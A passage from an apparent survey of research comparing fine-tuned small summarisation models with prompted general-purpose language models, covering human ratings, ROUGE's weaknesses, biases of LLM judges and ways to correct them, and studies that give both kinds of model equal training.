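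Goyal and colleagues compared three systems. BRIO was one of the best fine-tuned summarisers of the time, with separate versions trained on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Text-davinci-002, the predecessor of the davinci-003 that Parnell and colleagues later tested, was a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, tuned to follow instructions. Users also steer T0 with prompts, but its training included several standard summarisation datasets, so it lies between the other two. Goyal and colleagues instructed GPT-3 simply to summarise each CNN article in three sentences and each BBC article in one.

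The study used 100 articles from each outlet, all from 2022, so they were unlikely to be in GPT-3's training data. Sixty crowd workers per outlet took part, and three judged each article. They picked the best and worst summaries, with ties allowed, and gave their reasons. Goyal and colleagues told them to choose what they would like to see while browsing the web, without defining quality.

The table shows the percentage of articles for which a majority of the three readers chose each system. The ROUGE-L scores come from 500 older test articles per dataset.

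| | CNN: best | CNN: worst | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: best | BBC: worst | XSum: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36 | 24 | 31.4 | 20 | 56 | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8 | 67 | 28.5 | 30 | 29 | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 58 | 9 | 24.7 | 57 | 15 | 20.6 |

For the BBC, the ROUGE-L ranking of the three systems is the reverse of their ranking by readers' "best" votes. The ROUGE advantage may come from training on the same dataset. T0 scored higher than GPT-3 on the three datasets it had trained on, but slightly lower on Newsroom, which it had not trained on (21.4 to 22.2 on ROUGE-L).

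The BBC result is partly unfair to BRIO, which was trained on XSum articles with the first line removed. When it received complete articles, about 30% of its outputs were very poor, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". Goyal and colleagues replaced these by hand, either with another of BRIO's candidate summaries or with a new summary generated from the article without its first line. The new summaries often contained factual errors. Anyone using BRIO to summarise whole articles would face the same problem, but it tells us little about how well BRIO summarises the kind of input it was trained on.

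Goyal and colleagues also tested summaries focused on a particular name, using two names from each CNN article. Readers preferred GPT-3's summaries to those from CTRLSum, a fine-tuned BART model, for about 70% of the article-name pairs. They often said that GPT-3's summaries gave better context and were more coherent.

### Ratings on separate criteria

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked people to rate summaries on separate qualities instead of picking a favourite, which shows where each kind of model is stronger. They tested ten large language models, two fine-tuned ones (BRIO and Pegasus) and the reference summaries on 100 articles from each of CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Three crowd workers judged whether the article supported each summary (faithfulness, yes or no) and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The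 researchers removed the first line of the XSum articles, as in BRIO's training, to avoid the mismatch in Goyal and colleagues' test.

These are some of the average ratings for faithfulness (F), coherence (C) and relevance (R). Zhang and colleagues inferred the sizes of the instruction-tuned models from their names.

| System | CNN/DailyMail: F | C | R | XSum: F | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
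| GPT-3, 175 billion, no instruction tuning | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| GPT-3, 350 million, instruction-tuned | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 3.90 | 3.87 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |
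| Reference summaries | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |

Instruction tuning mattered much more than size, so contrasting "large" and "small" models is misleading. Without instruction tuning or examples, the 175-billion-parameter model often failed to follow the request and wrote irrelevant text. An instruction-tuned model with 350 million parameters, about the size of BART, wrote more coherent and relevant text on both datasets.

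On CNN/DailyMail, the fine-tuned models scored only about 0.2 points below the best GPT-3 model in coherence and relevance. This is compatible with GPT-3's large lead in Goyal and colleagues' vote, since a model with a slight but consistent advantage can win most forced choices. On XSum, the fine-tuned models were more coherent than GPT-3 given no examples, but raters found only 57% or 58% of their summaries faithful, compared with 97% of GPT-3's.

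### How copying a reference's faults can raise a score

The XSum references scored even lower on faithfulness, at 37%. These references are the opening lines of BBC articles. They are probably accurate in most cases, but they contain facts missing from the rest of the article, which is all the raters and models saw. A model trained on such pairs learns to include full names, ages and places in its summaries, and has to guess them when the input doesn't supply them.

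ROUGE can reward the guessing. Suppose the Eastmere archive always gives the council leader's full name, while the articles say only "Councillor Shah". Take a summary of *c* words with *m* matches to a reference of *r* words. If the model adds a first name that has a probability *q* of being right, its expected ROUGE-1 F1 changes from

2m / (c + r)   to   2(m + q) / (c + r + 1)

The second number is larger whenever q > m / (c + r), which is half the F1 score before the guess. For a summary that scores 0.40, a guess raises the score on average if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. The model could therefore get the name wrong three times out of four and still raise its average score. A reader who checks the summaries would count every wrong name as an error, but would not object to a general-purpose model writing "the council leader".

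Zhang and colleagues' results show that references can have this effect even without fine-tuning. When the prompt included five XSum references, the best GPT-3 model's faithfulness on XSum fell from 0.97 to 0.77, although its coherence rose. Its weights had not changed, so it could still write faithful one-sentence summaries, but the examples led it to write differently.

This also weakens the case against fine-tuned models. BRIO and Pegasus may have received poor ratings because they learned from poor summaries. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the comparison between zero-shot and fine-tuned models remains an open question. Goyal and colleagues likewise think a fine-tuned model might beat GPT-3 if it were trained on a large set of high-quality summaries. The readers' low ratings apply to fine-tuned models trained on text scraped from news sites.

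Poor references also distort the metrics. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between metrics and human raters with Kendall's tau, which compares how the two order each pair of systems. It runs from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same). On CNN/DailyMail, the tau between ROUGE-L and rated relevance was 0.72. On XSum, the tau between ROUGE-L and rated faithfulness was −0.27, so systems rated more faithful tended to have lower ROUGE-L scores.

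ROUGE-L scores matched human ratings more closely within each group of models than across groups. Among the prompted models, a ROUGE-L lead of more than 5 points on the 0–100 scale usually meant better ratings, but the scores still favoured fine-tuned models over prompted ones.

### Summaries by freelance writers

To get better references, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers and had three of them summarise each of 100 articles in around 50 words. The raters found these summaries far better than the original references and about as good as GPT-3's. With the new summaries as references, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum became clearly positive.

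They then showed pairs of summaries, one by a writer and one by GPT-3, to six people, one of whom had been among the writers. GPT-3 tended to exceed any word limit, so they asked it for 25 words to get an average of about 50. Overall, the judges liked both kinds equally, although GPT-3 copied longer unbroken stretches from the article, averaging about 12 words compared with about two for the writers. The judge who had also been a writer rarely copied in their own summaries, but preferred GPT-3's 57% of the time.

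To these judges, at least, GPT-3 was about as good as competent freelancers at writing short news summaries in English. It would be hard to argue that such a model lacks the capability to summarise news. But the experiment does not compare GPT-3 with a model fine-tuned on the freelancers' work. Fine-tuning would need thousands of their summaries, and 10,000 would cost $40,000 at the $4 per article the writers earned.

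### Simplification and grammar correction

Sottana, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics in the Era of GPT-4*, extended the comparison to text simplification and grammar correction. Three British reviewers with degrees in English language or literature scored 100 samples of each, along with 100 of news summarisation. For every sample, they saw the reference and the outputs of two OpenAI models and the open model with the best automatic score. The open models (T0pp, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML) had been instruction-tuned on many tasks, so they are only a rough substitute for small models fine-tuned on one.

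Sottana and colleagues turned each reviewer's scores into a ranking from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The table shows the average ranks for some of the criteria. "Older OpenAI model" means davinci-003 for summarisation and grammar, and an early InstructGPT for simplification.

| Criterion | Reference | Open model | Older OpenAI model | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation: relevance | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
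| Summarisation: consistency | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| Simplification: simplicity | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Simplification: meaning kept | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Grammar: errors fixed | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Grammar: meaning kept | 3.33 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Grammar: no over-correction | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.50 |

The summarisation results repeat the earlier pattern. ChatGPT had the lowest average ROUGE score of the three models (23.8, compared with 28.8 for T0pp), but the reviewers ranked it first and the reference summaries last on every criterion.

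The other two tasks are less favourable to ChatGPT, and each exposed a problem that a single overall rating would have hidden. In grammar correction, ChatGPT fixed the most errors but also changed text that was already correct, sometimes adding information. For a user who wants only the mistakes corrected, that is a failure, and flaws in the references do not explain it. In simplification, Flan-T5 ranked first for preserving meaning because it often returned the text unchanged.

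GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, did better in a more detailed evaluation of simplification. In *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification* (2024), people marked particular kinds of error instead of giving general scores, and GPT-4 generally made fewer errors than the previous best system. Automatic metrics could detect large differences in quality but were not sensitive enough to assess GPT-4's generally good output.

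### Medical summaries

The strongest case for a small fine-tuned model comes from medical research. In *Domain Adaptation for Multi-document Summarisation*, Hewapathirana, de Silva and colleagues (2025) took PRIMERA, a model designed to summarise several documents at once, and fine-tuned it on a collection of 20,000 systematic reviews to combine the findings of many studies into a short conclusion. They compared PRIMERA with four open general-purpose models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, prompted without examples.

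Fine-tuning raised PRIMERA's ROUGE-1 from 12.8 to 33.0, while the best prompted model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, scored 18.7. An LLM judge also gave PRIMERA the highest average grade on 50 summaries, 0.35 compared with 0.29 for Mistral 7B. Given the reported spread of the grades, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Hewapathirana and colleagues write that PRIMERA also beat the open models in human evaluation, but their published results don't support this. Three medical experts scored 50 samples from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence, coverage, conciseness and accuracy. The samples consisted only of PRIMERA's summaries and the references, and the paper reports how well the experts agreed but gives no average score for any system. The experts agreed more about PRIMERA's summaries than about the references on all five criteria, but they could also agree that a summary was poor,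 for example by all giving it 2 out of 5.

The sample outputs are better evidence. One review found that a class of antidepressants worked better than a placebo for a certain condition. PRIMERA's summary was consistent with this, but Llama's summary stated that there was no evidence to support using them. A difference in house style can't explain a reversed conclusion. PRIMERA also made mistakes, such as using a medically incorrect name for a heart condition, and a few chosen examples can't show how often either model is wrong. Hewapathirana and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning the open models or adding examples to the prompt might substantially improve them.

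*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden et al., 2023) compared medical experts' summaries with those of GPT-4, a much stronger general-purpose model, which was given as many worked examples as its prompt could hold. Five radiologists judged summaries of 100 radiology reports, and five hospital physicians judged summaries of 100 patient questions and 100 sets of progress notes. Without knowing who had written which summary, they said which was more complete, which had less false information and which had less unimportant information. On average across these three questions, they preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of cases and the expert's in 19%, and had no preference in 45%.

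GPT-4's summaries and the experts' were about equally long, so length cannot explain GPT-4's advantage in completeness. Van Veen and colleagues also found invented information in 5% of GPT-4's summaries and 12% of the experts'. In one case, a physician blamed the model for a urinary tract infection that the human expert had invented.

The experts' figure may overstate their errors. Van Veen and colleagues counted information as invented if a reader could not infer it from the input text. But doctors wrote some of these summaries while caring for the patients, and might have known things that the notes left out. Likewise, a true statement in an XSum reference counts as an error if its source is missing from the input.

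Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, question the study's headline claim because of its design and evaluation methods. Of the 30 clinical summarisation studies they reviewed, ten used only automatic metrics, and just one analysed risks to patient safety. Reported rates of invented content range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist for such studies.

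Van Veen and colleagues' reader study is indirect evidence on how small fine-tuned models compare with general-purpose ones, because they compared their fine-tuned FLAN-T5 (2.7 billion parameters) with GPT-4 only by automatic metrics. GPT-4 did far better on those metrics once it had enough examples. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a study from October 2026, also used people as the benchmark. It compared summaries of a medical consensus on rehabilitation after knee injuries and found the result stated in its title.

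### Less-resourced languages

Evidence from human readers is weakest for the languages in which fine-tuned models have their largest leads on ROUGE. In *Family Matters* (2025), two native Faroese speakers, both trained linguists, assessed how four 360-million-parameter models summarised 50 texts. The models could not produce recognisable summaries from an instruction alone, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on 151 Faroese texts with summaries. One of Anthropic's Claude models wrote those summaries because no Faroese summarisation dataset existed.

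The linguists did not rate any large general-purpose model, so the study can't show which kind of model Faroese readers would prefer. It does show that a small model may need task training before it can summarise at all, and that a large one was good enough to serve as its teacher. Mondshine and colleagues' ratings in eight languages cover large general-purpose models but no fine-tuned ones. A direct test of Parnell and colleagues' claim would require speakers of Bengali or Ukrainian to read summaries from both kinds of model side by side.

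### Why the results differ

The general-purpose models in these comparisons differed widely in capability. Readers preferred the output of GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas PRIMERA was compared with small open models prompted without examples. The 3-billion-parameter Llama contradicted a review's findings, but that error is weak evidence of what GPT-4, or a model from 2026, would do with the same review.

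The training data differed too: BRIO was trained on website highlights and opening lines, which readers did not like much, while PRIMERA was trained on the conclusions of systematic reviews, written by people who had studied the evidence. PRIMERA's case is closer to the one in which Goyal and colleagues expected fine-tuning to do better. They also thought that readers in niche fields might prefer specialised models. PRIMERA's gains were partly specific to its field, since its ROUGE-1 on news fell from 42.0 to 39.1 after the medical training.

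The developer of GPT-3 and ChatGPT trained them on human preferences, and Goyal and colleagues note that this training may have included judgements of summaries. Asking people which summary they like, as these tests did, could therefore favour such models, much as ROUGE favours a model trained on the references. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* that preference training makes ChatGPT prioritise good language over fidelity to the source. It may then score too highly in human evaluations without specific criteria, where raters can follow general tastes unrelated to the article.

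### What a preference can miss

Readers influenced by fluent writing may overlook factual errors, which take effort to find. Goyal and colleagues told their readers to check the facts, but a crowd worker comparing three summaries may not check every number. Zhang and colleagues asked about faithfulness separately, which offers some reassurance. The best GPT-3 model scored at least 0.97 for faithfulness on both datasets when given no examples, so its popularity in news summarisation was probably not due to fluent but false summaries.

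Length had little effect on the vote for GPT-3, although longer summaries can seem more informative. Its summaries were on average nine words longer than BRIO's, but the correlation between a summary's extra length and its extra votes, compared with the next best system, was only 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC. The prompt kept these summaries fairly short by limiting the number of sentences, so GPT-3 may not be as popular with every prompt. Readers might have disliked, for example, the 220-word output that davinci-003 gave Parnell and colleagues for the Yahoo article.

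Readers also disagreed much more than the averages suggest. Goyal and colleagues' three readers all agreed that GPT-3's summary was the best for fewer than 30% of the articles, and for more than 60% of the CNN articles, at least one of them chose BRIO's. When Zhang and colleagues' judges compared GPT-3 with the freelance writers, their agreement on overall preference was only 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The judges had stable but different tastes, so the even overall result does not mean that each of them found the summaries equally good.

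Sottana and colleagues report a far higher average alpha of 0.88, but they calculated it from each reviewer's overall ranking of the four systems. Reviewers can agree on which system is better over 100 texts and still disagree about many of the individual texts.

The choice of raters matters most when the summaries have a particular use. Reiter (2024) considers human ratings especially valuable for subtle qualities such as trust and safety, if the raters are representative users or experts in the field. He cites a study in which experts rated the safety of GPT's responses to people struggling with their diets, a task for which crowd workers could not replace them.

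The same applies to house style. A sub-editor who needs one line for the Eastmere archive would reject the general-purpose model's three sentences about the swimming pool, even if other readers liked them, and print the small model's version. To find out which model suits the newspaper, evaluators should give the general-purpose model the style guide that new staff get, then show both models' summaries to the sub-editor.

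## Language models as judges and as writers of references

Human ratings are expensive. Palen-Michel and Lignos write that having people rate summaries in even some of their languages would have cost thousands of dollars, which they did not have. Like many researchers, they had a language model grade the summaries instead. An LLM judge can work without a reference summary, so the style of the references need not affect its grades, but the judge can have its own biases.

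### What a judge receives and returns

The experimenter writes a prompt containing the article, one or two summaries, the criteria and the scale. In direct assessment, the judge grades one summary, often from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it gets two summaries and picks the better one. The prompt can also include a reference summary, but then the judge may mark a summary down for including different facts than the reference does, much as ROUGE does.

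The false summary "EASTMERE: Council reopens pool over £2m roof bill" scored 0.88 on ROUGE-1. A competent judge with access to the article should give it a low grade, because the council voted to close the pool. For accurate summaries, the grade depends on the criteria, which might include the newspaper's style guide.

Yang Liu and colleagues introduced G-Eval in 2023 to prompt a general-purpose model to act as a judge. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining chain-of-thought prompting with form-filling. Ryu and colleagues used a version that grades coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance separately. When gpt-oss-20b translated articles into less-resourced languages and then summarised them, its summaries averaged 4.03 for fluency but only 3.24 for consistency, a difference that a single overall grade would have hidden.

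M-Prometheus is a family of models trained specifically for judging. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025, *M-Prometheus*) made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The prompt includes a rubric that describes the criteria and what each grade means. The model writes feedback and then either gives a grade from 1 to 5 or chooses between two responses.

To create the new training examples, Pombal and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write five responses to each instruction, one for each grade from 1 to 5. No human graded these examples, so M-Prometheus learned to predict the grade Claude was asked to target, which may differ from the grade a reader would give.

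### Why M-Prometheus favoured Aya-Expanse

Palen-Michel and Lignos had M-Prometheus grade summaries without reference summaries, using a rubric that covered content, accuracy, coherence, fluency, concision and use of the right language in a single grade. M-Prometheus tended to grade Aya-Expanse higher than the fine-tuned mT5, which had done better on ROUGE and BERTScore.

Palen-Michel and Lignos also plotted M-Prometheus's grades for Llama 3.3's summaries against the other metrics. The grades followed the metrics fairly well in English but less closely in less-resourced languages, where summaries graded 4 or 5 even tended to have slightly lower ROUGE and BERTScore results. The researchers conclude that M-Prometheus may be less reliable in these languages. But they report no correlation coefficients or human ratings, and the mismatch could also come from the metrics, which agreed poorly with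 the human ratings that Mondshine and colleagues collected.

Palen-Michel and Lignos suggest two explanations for the higher grades. M-Prometheus may detect aspects of quality that reference-based metrics miss. This is plausible because mT5's summaries consisted largely of copied words, and a copied sentence can match the reference and still make a poor summary. Alternatively, M-Prometheus may be biased towards large models that, like it, were trained mostly on well-resourced languages. Its fine-tuning data covered six languages. Pombal and colleagues tested it in 30, none of which are among the 13 LR-Sum languages in which Palen-Michel and Lignos tested the larger models.

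To separate the two explanations, speakers of each language could grade both models' summaries of the same articles without knowing which model wrote which. For each article, let *h* be the readers' grade for Aya-Expanse minus their grade for mT5, and let *j* be the same difference in the judge's grades. The experimenter then fits the line

j = a + b × h

If M-Prometheus responds only to the qualities that readers care about, *a* should be close to zero, because the judge should favor neither side on average when readers have no preference. A clearly positive *a* would mean that M-Prometheus favors Aya-Expanse more than readers do. Each article needs several readers, because random errors in *h* flatten the line and can make *a* look positive when there is no bias.

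A smaller test needs only one speaker of each language, who inserts a serious factual error into some of Aya-Expanse's summaries. If M-Prometheus still grades these summaries above accurate and otherwise adequate ones from mT5, the higher grades can hardly be due to better quality.

### Judges outside English

Some judges can barely tell damaged text from normal text in less-resourced languages. For *MTQ-Eval*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2025) took passages in 115 languages, swapped three to six words in some of them, and asked two open models with 8 billion parameters to rate each passage as high or low quality. On Matthews correlation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 scored 0.29 in well-resourced languages and 0.11 in less-resourced ones, while Aya-Expanse scored 0.19 and 0.12. Swapping words does less damage in languages with flexible word order, so perfect scores were not possible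 in every language. Still, a model that misses most scrambled passages is unlikely to grade fluency well.

Training Aya-Expanse on similar passages raised its score to 0.50 in well-resourced languages but lowered it to 0.07 in the others, so training a model to judge doesn't help much when it can't understand the language.

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, compared judges in English, Spanish and Basque on two sets of graded answers to general instructions. Three people graded each answer in FLASK, while GPT-4o wrote the answers in RECON to match particular grades. Zubiaga and colleagues also fine-tuned Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque, on about 100,000 graded answers produced the same way as RECON's. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each judge's grades and those in the two sets.

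| Judge | RECON: English | Spanish | Basque | FLASK (human grades): English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, zero-shot | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Latxa 70B, zero-shot | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Latxa 8B, zero-shot | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
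| Latxa 8B, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

On RECON, M-Prometheus is almost as good as GPT-5.2. But its correlation with human grades is half as high in English and even lower in Basque, where it accounts for only about 5% of the variation. This makes it harder to trust M-Prometheus's preference for Aya-Expanse in languages such as Khmer.

Fine-tuning improved the small Latxa judge on both sets. It made the large one better on RECON but worse on FLASK in all three languages. Elsewhere, the paper gives lower zero-shot figures for the large model on FLASK (0.52, 0.42 and 0.37), but even these are above the fine-tuned results. With each round of fine-tuning, the large model gave more answers the top grade. Its grades correlated better with human grades for conciseness and readability but worse for factuality and logical correctness. Like fine-tuned summarisers, fine-tuned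 judges seem to learn some things that are specific to the source of their training data.

FLASK has its own limits as evidence about summaries. Its tasks are general, and people graded the answers in English before Zubiaga and colleagues machine-translated them. A Basque answer can therefore have a high grade even if the translation made it worse.

### Length and position

Judges often choose the longer summary. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and asked four judges to compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then had the models revise their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. The average difference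 in length fell to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to about 57%.

Some of the original 74% could reflect real quality, since a longer summary can include more of the important facts. Revising the summaries may also have changed their content, and nobody asked human readers which they preferred.

Padding a text without improving it is a cleaner test of whether a judge favours length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared responses with padded versions and, separately, with shortened ones. On a scale where 0 means no preference and positive scores mean a preference for padding, a Llama judge scored +0.44 and a Claude judge −0.12. The Llama judge also chose the complete response over the shortened one 88% of the time, so it could detect missing content and still favour padding.

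The order of the summaries matters too. When Zarei and colleagues made judges choose between two summaries and then swapped the order, the judges picked the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. They usually favoured the position next to the article. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% when judges could call a pair equal and first wrote an analysis of each summary on separate criteria, compared with judging the same criteria without either change. But with both changes, the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, mostly because the judges called so many pairs equal.

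### A preference for their own text, or for any model's

A judge may also favour its own output or that of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this self-preference statistically and found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Llama 3 8B graded its own output too harshly. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures family preference with a simple subtraction:

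Δ = W(judge from the same family) − average W(other judges)

Here W is the percentage of comparisons that a model wins with a given judge. A model that really is better should win more often with every judge, and the subtraction removes that shared advantage. For feedback about stories, Δ was +3.8 points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen.

This type of preference can't explain M-Prometheus's grades for Aya-Expanse, because M-Prometheus is derived from Qwen and none of the summaries came from Qwen. A general preference for text written by chat models could explain them, but the subtraction wouldn't reveal it because all the judges would share it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found evidence of such a general preference, but no detectable extra preference for a judge's own model. It also cites a comparison of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured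 their own text and nine disfavoured it.

Fang and colleagues found a similar general preference in summarisation. They took human-written summaries of 95 to 105 words from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, a collection of how-to articles, and asked five models for summaries of about 100 words. Nine judges of up to about 12 billion parameters then compared each model's summary with the human one in both orders, and rarely chose the human summary. For all but the smallest judge, the preference for the model's summary was stronger when the two summaries shared fewer words and phrases.

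A judge with this tendency would often prefer the summary that ROUGE scores lower, since ROUGE penalises the same differences from the reference that go with a higher grade from the judge. However, Fang and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the judges may have been right. Readers in earlier studies also disliked many CNN/DailyMail references. A fine-tuned model's summary may resemble a human one in style but is not one, so the result only suggests how a judge would grade mT5's summaries.

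### Replacing the references

A language model can write new references for ROUGE or BERTScore instead of grading summaries itself. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* with two chat models, Qwen1.5-72B and Llama2-70B, which summarised each article in two sentences. To test the new references, they calculated Kendall's tau between the metrics' scores and three existing sets of human ratings. The table shows the averages.

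| Metric and human rating | Original references | Written by Qwen1.5 | Written by Llama2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, relevance | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| BERTScore, relevance | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| ROUGE-L, coherence | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore, coherence | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The metrics agreed much more closely with ratings of relevance, especially for XSum, where ROUGE-L's agreement rose from 0.26 to 0.71 with Qwen1.5's references. Agreement on coherence changed much less, and for XSum it fell. This makes sense, because XSum's original references are fluent despite their faulty content.

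New references can also introduce a new bias, as the Eastmere story shows. Suppose a chat model writes the reference "Eastmere council will close its swimming pool in March because a new roof would cost £2 million." Against this reference, the fine-tuned model's headline scores 0.50 on ROUGE-1, and the paraphrase that begins "Local authority closes swimming baths" scores 0.55. Against the archive's reference, the same two summaries scored 0.40 and 0.10, so changing the reference reversed their ranking.

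Xu and colleagues recognise that a model may score too highly when another from its family wrote the references, and they average the results from both sets of references to reduce this risk. Their figures show no sign of this bias. Switching from references written by Qwen1.5 to those written by Llama2 raised the average BERTScore of the two instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models by 0.7 and 0.9 points, and that of the four Qwen2 models by 0.6 to 1.1.

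Averaging can't remove a bias that both authors share, such as one towards the style of chat models. With the new references, BRIO, the fine-tuned news summariser, had an average BERTScore of 69.9, behind Llama 3.2's instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model at 74.4. In Xu and colleagues' human check, six people rated five systems on 20 articles, and their ranking matched BERTScore's exactly. But none of the five had been fine-tuned specifically for summarisation, so the check doesn't show whether readers would also rank Llama above BRIO.

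### Correcting a judge with human grades

A judge can supplement ROUGE by checking each summary against the article and applying criteria that the references don't represent. But a good overall correlation with human ratings doesn't rule out that the judge favours one of the systems.

Suppose a general-purpose model and a small fine-tuned model each summarise 1,000 articles, and the judge prefers the general-purpose model's summary for 70% of them. People then compare the summaries of 100 randomly chosen articles, without knowing which model wrote which, using the same criteria as the judge. In this sample, the judge prefers the general-purpose model 68 times and the people prefer it 56 times. The judge's excess is 12 points, so the corrected result is

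70 − (68 − 56) = 58%

The correction removes the bias on average, but the human sample still limits the precision. If the judge and the people disagree on 30 of the 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5.3 points. The human choices alone would give 5.0 points, so the judge's thousand verdicts have added nothing. If the judge and the people disagree on only 12 pairs, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, roughly what 200 human comparisons would give.

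When the two models are fairly evenly matched, this method therefore helps only if the judge disagrees with people on fewer than about a quarter of the pairs. Some judges will not be that accurate. Zarei and colleagues cite research in which judges agreed with experts only about two thirds of the time on tasks that require specialist knowledge.

The same method works for grades from 1 to 5. For each model and language, the experimenter calculates how much higher the judge's grades are than the human grades on average, then subtracts that difference from the judge's grades. The corrections are separate because one measured on Aya-Expanse's Spanish summaries may be wrong for mT5's Khmer summaries.

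## Experiments that give the models the same examples or the same training

Correcting a judge's bias makes the grades fairer, but it cannot make up for differences in the training or examples each model received. In most of the comparisons so far, the small model had trained on hundreds or thousands of task examples, while the general-purpose model got an instruction and sometimes an example or two. Some researchers have tried to remove that difference by giving both models the same few examples or by putting every model through the same training before the test.

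### One model adapted in two ways

By 2023, several studies had concluded that fine-tuned models handle inputs unlike their training examples worse than prompted models do. Most of these studies had prompted a very large model, such as GPT-3, and fine-tuned a far smaller one, such as the 350-million-parameter RoBERTa-large, so they varied both method and size. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on models of the same size. They both fine-tuned and prompted seven models from OPT, an open family that shares the same pretraining data, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. In the main test, they gave each method 16 examples and repeated the comparison with ten different draws.

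The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On sentences from the same collection as the examples, fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well. In a harder test, the two sentences shared most of their words whether or not the second followed from the first. For example, "The swimmer thanked the councillor" doesn't follow from "The councillor thanked the swimmer", but a model that relies only on shared words would get this pair wrong.

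The table shows the fine-tuned model's average accuracy on the harder test minus the prompted model's, in percentage points. The 16 examples came from two collections, RTE and MNLI.

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 125 million | −11 | −7 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
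| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

The top row has the same design as the earlier studies and leads to the same conclusion, that prompting is better. When the models were the same size, fine-tuning was well ahead of prompting in two cases and about level in the third. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the two methods generalise similarly and that both vary greatly with model size and the number of examples.

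The result provides little evidence about length or house style, because the models had almost no format to learn. Every task had two possible answers, and the researchers only checked which of two words, such as "Yes" and "No", the model rated more probable. Prompt length also limited the number of examples, since 32 from RTE already exceeded OPT's limit of 2,048 tokens.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that even this comparison was only partly equal, because models can interpret the same instruction differently, they may have seen public datasets before, and each method has its own best settings. To avoid these problems, they created artificial languages, in which a grammar generates strings of symbols. They gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 strings, either for fine-tuning or in the prompt, with no instruction.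 They then checked whether each model assigned new valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones, including some that differed from valid strings by only a few symbols.

Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same grammar, although prompting came close in some models. The two methods did equally well on strings from a different grammar, but they succeeded only when that grammar was similar to the first.

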